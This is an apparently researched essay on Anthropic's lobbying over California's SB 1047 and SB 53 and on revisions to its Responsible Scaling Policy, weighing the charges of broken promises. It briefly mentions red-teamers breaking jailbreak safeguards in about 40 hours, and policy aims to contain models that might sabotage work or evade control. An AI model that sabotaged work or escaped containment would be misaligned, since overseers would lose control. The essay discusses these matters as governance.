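Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told the news site Vox that Anthropic's amendments touched the remit of every committee in the Legislature, which would give each committee another chance to kill the bill. In 2024, a LessWrong commenter replied that this "seems worth looking into and would be pretty bad". The commenter helped to run LessWrong and had lost about ten hours to Anthropic's web scraper overloading the site, and could have been Habryka or a colleague. The comment adds no evidence for Tegmark's claim.

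The danger Tegmark described did not come about, whatever Anthropic intended. *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (Campus Technology, 2024) reports that the bill left the Appropriations Committee with its amendments and went to the Assembly floor. Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic of AI companies, agreed in the same discussion that Anthropic's policy advocacy seemed bad, but he rejected the Vox article's thesis and thought Anthropic was doing much better than a purely selfish company would.

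The most serious charges came from Mikhail Samin in November 2025. He wrote that Anthropic had lobbied hard to weaken the bill, had tried to kill it, and had done better than other AI companies only because of pressure from its own staff. He also said that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had significantly affected the lobbying. Outsiders cannot check part of his case because it rested on private sources.

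Samin overstated what was in the public letter when he wrote that Anthropic had opposed both a requirement to develop protocols and all enforcement before harm. In fact Anthropic asked for a legal duty to develop, publish and implement a protocol, and accepted state enforcement of that duty. His view of the August letter was better supported. People writing to a California governor about a bill normally state their position in the subject line. Amodei did not write "support" there, although Anthropic had stated its position in the subject line of the July letter. Samin thought the governor's staff would therefore not have counted the August letter as one of support. Supporters of the bill nevertheless cited Anthropic's favourable judgement in their campaign.

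Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who writes on the forum in a personal capacity, answered Samin's three charges with "complicated, false, and false". He called the first complicated because he thought Anthropic had tried to move a strong bill that could not become law towards a weaker one that could. He denied that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill or had behaved better only under internal pressure.

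### Did Anthropic weaken the bill?

The amendments weakened the bill as a way to act before a disaster. They removed most of the state's power to fine developers whose poor precautions had not yet hurt anyone, and the office that would have specialised in judging those precautions. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, also reported that the amendments gave the government less power over AI labs. The new publication and audit rules partly made up for this because they would have helped outsiders spot a bad protocol, though outsiders could not have fined the developer.

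Weakening the bill did not necessarily make it worse. One LessWrong analysis of the July letter treated the Attorney General's power to sue over a bad testing plan as the bill's main way of preventing a catastrophe, and also the main way it could impose costs without any benefit. The author was unsure whether the July bill was good overall, and expected Anthropic's full list of changes to greatly reduce its effect, good or bad. The author leaned weakly towards keeping the regulator, the Frontier Model Division, as a gamble, but agreed with Anthropic about removing the uniform pricing rule, which looked like a favour to one of the bill's sponsors.

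Anthropic helped cause the changes. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". The final text closely follows several of Anthropic's specific requests. But Calvin credits academics and open-source developers as well as industry, and says that startups and larger companies had objected to the pricing rule. Wiener also turned down several of Anthropic's requests. The record supports calling Anthropic a major influence on the August amendments, but it does not show which of them Wiener would have made anyway.

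It is harder to judge whether a stronger bill could have become law. A sceptical reader asked Hatfield-Dodds how Anthropic's leaders had been so sure that it could not, and whether strong support from one of the three or so leading AI companies would have improved its chances. The reader also thought Anthropic could have accepted amendments while saying publicly that the original was better. These are good points, and the Senate vote makes them harder to dismiss. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 before Anthropic sent its letter (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), so a stronger bill could get through at least one house.

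But the governor vetoed even the weaker bill, so the concessions did not achieve the purpose Hatfield-Dodds gave for them. Opposition to the bill went well beyond Anthropic's complaints. *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* traces arguments against it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to members of Congress and then to Nancy Pelosi, and notes that Google opposed it in several letters. A stronger bill would have faced the same governor and the same opponents, so it would probably have failed too. Anthropic's full support might have changed that, but nobody can test it now.

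### SB 53

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, also by Wiener. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, before it became law, this time without waiting for a list of amendments. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported that no other large AI company had yet endorsed the bill. Anthropic still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

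Anthropic said it supported SB 53 after carefully considering the lessons of SB 1047. It had concluded that a law should require companies to disclose their safety practices without prescribing technical measures. SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and would generally have 15 days to report serious incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024 instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 that month.

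## The policy's revisions from 2024 to 2026 and the charge of broken promises

While California debated its two bills, Anthropic was rewriting the policy it had cited to legislators as an example. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it loosened the rules for deciding when a model needed them.

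According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. They had to test every six months instead of every three. Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how big the margin should be. Passing the autonomy tasks no longer triggered ASL-3 and led only to more testing and faster work on safeguards. The new version was stricter in one respect, adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

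Anthropic also admitted four lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to show the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have found them, so Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. But in three of the four cases it then changed the rule so that the same conduct would comply.

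### ASL-4 and the insiders

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each safety level before developing models at the level below. It explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the shorter log on its website, Anthropic called these "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced.

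The journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of failing to define ASL-4 as promised. Hubinger disputed this, and he was partly right. Version 2.1 described two capabilities that would require more than ASL-3 protection: substantially helping a moderately resourced state's weapons programme and dramatically accelerating AI progress. But the 2023 promise also covered tests for warning signs, and Karnofsky later conceded that the old policy gave little detail about the ASL-4 standard. Anthropic partly kept the promise, then withdrew the rest less than two months before it released its first model under ASL-3.

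On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is plausible, but the timing matters because Hubinger had named ASL-3 security as the condition that could force a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that people had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal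 the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If they were right about the standard, Anthropic avoided having to delay Opus 4 by changing the rule. If the standard had never covered such employees, the amendment only made this explicit.

### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic abandoned that commitment in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, and that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

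The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. This is the division as it stood in version 3.4:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
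| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, with much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work it has access to | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Argue strongly that models will not commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of catastrophe |
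| Automate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Argue strongly that state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves are all contained |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the last column unilaterally. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

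Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has built such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This duty probably does not apply if a rival is two months behind. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the duty would seldom delay Anthropic for long. The second situation arises only when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match.

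Four smaller revisions followed, up to version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. In version 3.1 Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. In 3.2 it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In 3.4 it clarified the threshold for automated research, on which the promises to delay and the mandatory outside review both depend. The threshold is meant to capture a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Anthropic will not count it as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady.

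*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments a company would not follow. It also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Habryka's charge

Habryka agreed that Anthropic was right to drop the old policy. He called it "obviously unworkable" and wrote that it "should have never been published, given what Anthropic is trying to do". But he thought people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promises.

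He also thought that Anthropic should stop scaling and put its efforts into campaigning for a pause, but he did not want the old policy to be its reason. In his view, a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had sabotaged itself with a careless promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. His complaint is therefore compatible with most of Anthropic's arguments for version 3.0.

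Habryka's main evidence is his own testimony. Commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. He said that when he questioned them about a different promise he thought Anthropic had broken, they replied that whatever anyone had vaguely said before, the RSP was an explicit commitment, and he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Outsiders cannot check these conversations. He also gave a public example, quoting Hubinger's 2023 rebuke to Akash, the commenter who had said it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Habryka said such dismissals were routine and noted that Hatfield-Dodds had marked his agreement with Hubinger's comment.

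People generally understood ASL-4 to require security against state-backed hackers. Habryka had said for years that this was unachievable, and he correctly predicted that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. By his account, almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this, and many told him to defer to the company's security chief. Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, has since written that he saw no plausible way to reach such security in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. In 2023 he already privately believed this would be true if powerful AI arrived very soon, but he hoped that companies would "figure something out".

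Habryka thought the overconfidence had done damage beyond Anthropic. People told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he replied that China would steal the weights, they pointed to Anthropic's promise to prevent this. A commenter who followed AI security said they had never heard anyone in that field cite Anthropic's policy. Habryka answered that he meant people outside computer security, including AI safety researchers and leaders in effective altruism.

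### The promise not to advance the frontier

The earlier promise was that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art in AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less about the company because it "commits to not push the frontier". He said they later offered the RSP as reassurance instead. Mowshowitz had the same impression of the original promise, and thought Anthropic must have known that people were basing major decisions on it. Many employees denied that Anthropic had broken any such promise.

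By 2026 Anthropic was at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Neither point settles what anyone promised in 2022. The philosopher Robert Long suggested that the official position had never strictly implied a promise, but that Anthropic had given a strong impression of one and benefited from it. Habryka conceded that most of the evidence was private and would look ambiguous to outsiders. He thought the case about the RSP was much stronger because people could read the policy and the comments defending it.

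### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for version 3.0, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. He had helped METR develop the idea of RSPs but joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025. He said he had never thought it was a good idea for responsible companies to slow down alone while others carried on, and he did not present the change as a reluctant retreat.

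He argued that a rigid commitment helps only if its author predicts the future well. Otherwise it ties a company to burdensome measures that reduce risk only a little. Staff then try to satisfy the letter of the rule, and people inside and outside the company begin to resent safety work. He thought targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. His example was the ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks, which led many departments to cooperate on work they would otherwise have neglected.

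Habryka doubted this success because he believed a determined attacker could get past the safeguards in about ten hours. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had excluded from the ASL-3 protections at the time, and Habryka accepted that he might be wrong. One of the testers then reported that breaking the biological safeguards had taken them roughly 40 hours, and that the vulnerability had since been patched. Karnofsky's example still holds, though it shows a policy producing useful work rather than stopping a company.

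Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down alone, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its first threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and required more subjective judgement than it liked. This supports both Karnofsky's worry and Habryka's 2023 argument that a company under commercial pressure would find a way to pass its own tests.

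Karnofsky also pointed to a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a company that paused in this situation to look alarmist, while its rivals raised money and hired more easily. He thought a pause might be right in some future circumstances and had privately written down what those might be, but he did not trust himself to turn them into a good rule. Habryka asked him to publish the document.

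Karnofsky rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, saying that this revision had taken about a year of work. He wanted people to judge changes on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That is a sensible way to treat a plan, but a commitment treated this way is hardly a promise. People ask for promises because they expect the other party to later see good reasons to do something else.

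### The other replies from Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors continued. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, endorsed a comment that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led towards an international agreement, but not the same writer's claim that racing was now the right move. Bowman said Anthropic had misjudged how the political environment would develop and was trying to work out which "firm commitments" would have the most leverage. He thought the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could verify more of what the company did.

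Habryka replied that nobody can experiment with firm commitments in this way, because a commitment is not firm if its maker is trying out different ones. Anthropic partly meets this objection by not calling the Roadmap goals hard commitments. But it still lists competitor-related "commitments", which its board can amend, and Karnofsky already expects a version 4.0. The argument from competition explains why keeping the promise would have hurt Anthropic, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

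Hubinger said Habryka had misunderstood the 2023 quotation. Hubinger had told Akash that the lines were in the text, not that they would never move. He also said he had always expected RSPs to work mainly by leading to regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, and thought people should therefore put less weight on the old approach. He said version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

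Habryka pointed out that Akash had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause. He imagined a LessWrong user who worries that the site might pass private messages to third parties. The site's staff tell the user, rather rudely, that the privacy policy plainly forbids this. A week later, they change the policy under a clause that allows them to, and send the messages. The staff described the policy's text correctly, but the user would still have good reason to feel misled.

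Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought the Hubinger quotation was a poor example of what Habryka was complaining about, but he admitted that staff had overstated how firm the policy was. His admission is more useful than anything in the argument over the quotation, because it supports the part of Habryka's testimony that outsiders cannot check.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Habryka accepts that the policy always allowed revision. Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly, before any model made a decision necessary, so it followed the procedure it had set out. But the earlier versions also described when Anthropic might relax its main obligation. Version 1.0 allowed this in an extreme emergency. Version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was crossing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but required it to acknowledge the danger and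 press the US government to act. In version 3.0, Anthropic did not claim that either condition had been met. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and used its general power to amend the policy to remove the obligation.

A reader could reasonably, but mistakenly, have taken those exceptions as the real limits of the promise. Karnofsky came close to conceding this when he wrote that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Habryka's charge holds up on this point, because Anthropic withdrew something that it had called a public commitment and that its staff had defended as one.

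It is harder to show that anyone meant to deceive. Habryka argued that the employees concerned were too senior to have been misled themselves, since they had drafted the policy, and that they gained socially and financially from people's trust in it. Those gains could be a motive for deception, but they don't prove it. In 2023 Hubinger proposed the prediction market on a security pause, which suggests that he believed what he said. Habryka had doubted the policy from the start, so it did not mislead him. People who joined Anthropic, or stopped criticising it, because they believed the policy would hold have the strongest complaint.

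### A delay without a rule

In November 2026 Anthropic did roughly what version 1.0 would have required of a company with unfinished security. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

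The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without a rule that forces it to. It fits equally well with Habryka's claim that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. The company's shares rose on the news, so investors seemed not to mind, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

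Anthropic has also moved some way towards the campaign Habryka wanted. In June it called for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down, as The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reported. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. But he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and this remains his biggest disagreement with Habryka.
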